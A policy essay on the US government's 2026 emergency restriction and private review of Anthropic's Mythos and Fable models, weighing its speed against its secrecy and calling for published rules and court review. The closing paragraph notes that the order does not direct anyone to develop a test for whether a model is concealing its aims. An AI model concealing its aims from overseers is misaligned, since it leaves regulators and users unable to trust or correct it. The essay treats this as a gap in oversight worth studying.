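Supporters of the American approach can point to its speed, as Commerce Department spokesman Benno Kass did in defending the June review (Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Officials stopped a model within hours and settled the dispute in 18 days, much faster than BIS handles an ordinary export licence. Europe's enforcement powers took effect more than five years after its law was proposed. Informal talks also let the government and Anthropic agree on a technical fix that no legislator would have thought to put in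 a law. BGR calls the voluntary framework a workable starting point.

This is a good defence of a short emergency hold on a model, but a weaker one of what came afterwards, because officials can move quickly and still publish their rules. Mayer Brown points out that BIS's export regulations include a holding category for items it needs to control before it has classified them properly. BIS could have used it to publish the technical features that worried the government, so that every developer would know about them. By October the White House had held a finished framework for more than two months, so urgency no longer explained why nobody else could read it.

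Four days after the first letter, Kahn (2026) wrote in *Decision on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* that the United States had a licensing regime it did not want to admit to. If the government denies that it licenses models, a company has no refusal to appeal and Congress has no licensing decisions to inspect. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that officials were making policy through private letters to individual companies. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models under a transparent process set by statute. The Center for American Progress similarly recommends a temporary power to restrict a model, with disclosure and court review.

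A permanent office could probably handle the work. Suppose five developers each submit six new or substantially changed models a year, and each review takes the full 30 days. That adds up to 900 days of review a year, or about two or three reviews under way at any time. The FDA's test reviewers faced far more in spring 2020, so the number of applications wouldn't justify relying on improvised calls and letters.

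The American record weakens one of the main disanalogies with pandemic response, that AI policy was expected to be easier because officials would have time to write careful rules before an emergency. Officials did have time, and President Biden's order of October 2023 had already set agencies some of the same tasks as President Trump's later order, as the Congressional Research Service notes. But Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office, more than 16 months before he signed his own. When a model with alarming abilities appeared, the government had to build much of its review under pressure, as the FDA did with COVID-19 tests.

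In both cases officials acted on poor information and eased the restriction within weeks. But the FDA published its policies and authorisations, while only the government and a few companies could see the standard for AI models, if there was one. Anthropic was rich enough to negotiate with a cabinet secretary. Its customers had no part in the talks, and a small developer would have struggled to get the same attention.

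The June letter is also evidence against Yudkowsky's 2021 view that governments would most likely do nothing until people died. Officials restricted two popular products because of what foreign hackers might do with them. But this was a familiar kind of threat, and the June order does not direct anyone to develop a test for whether a model is concealing its aims.
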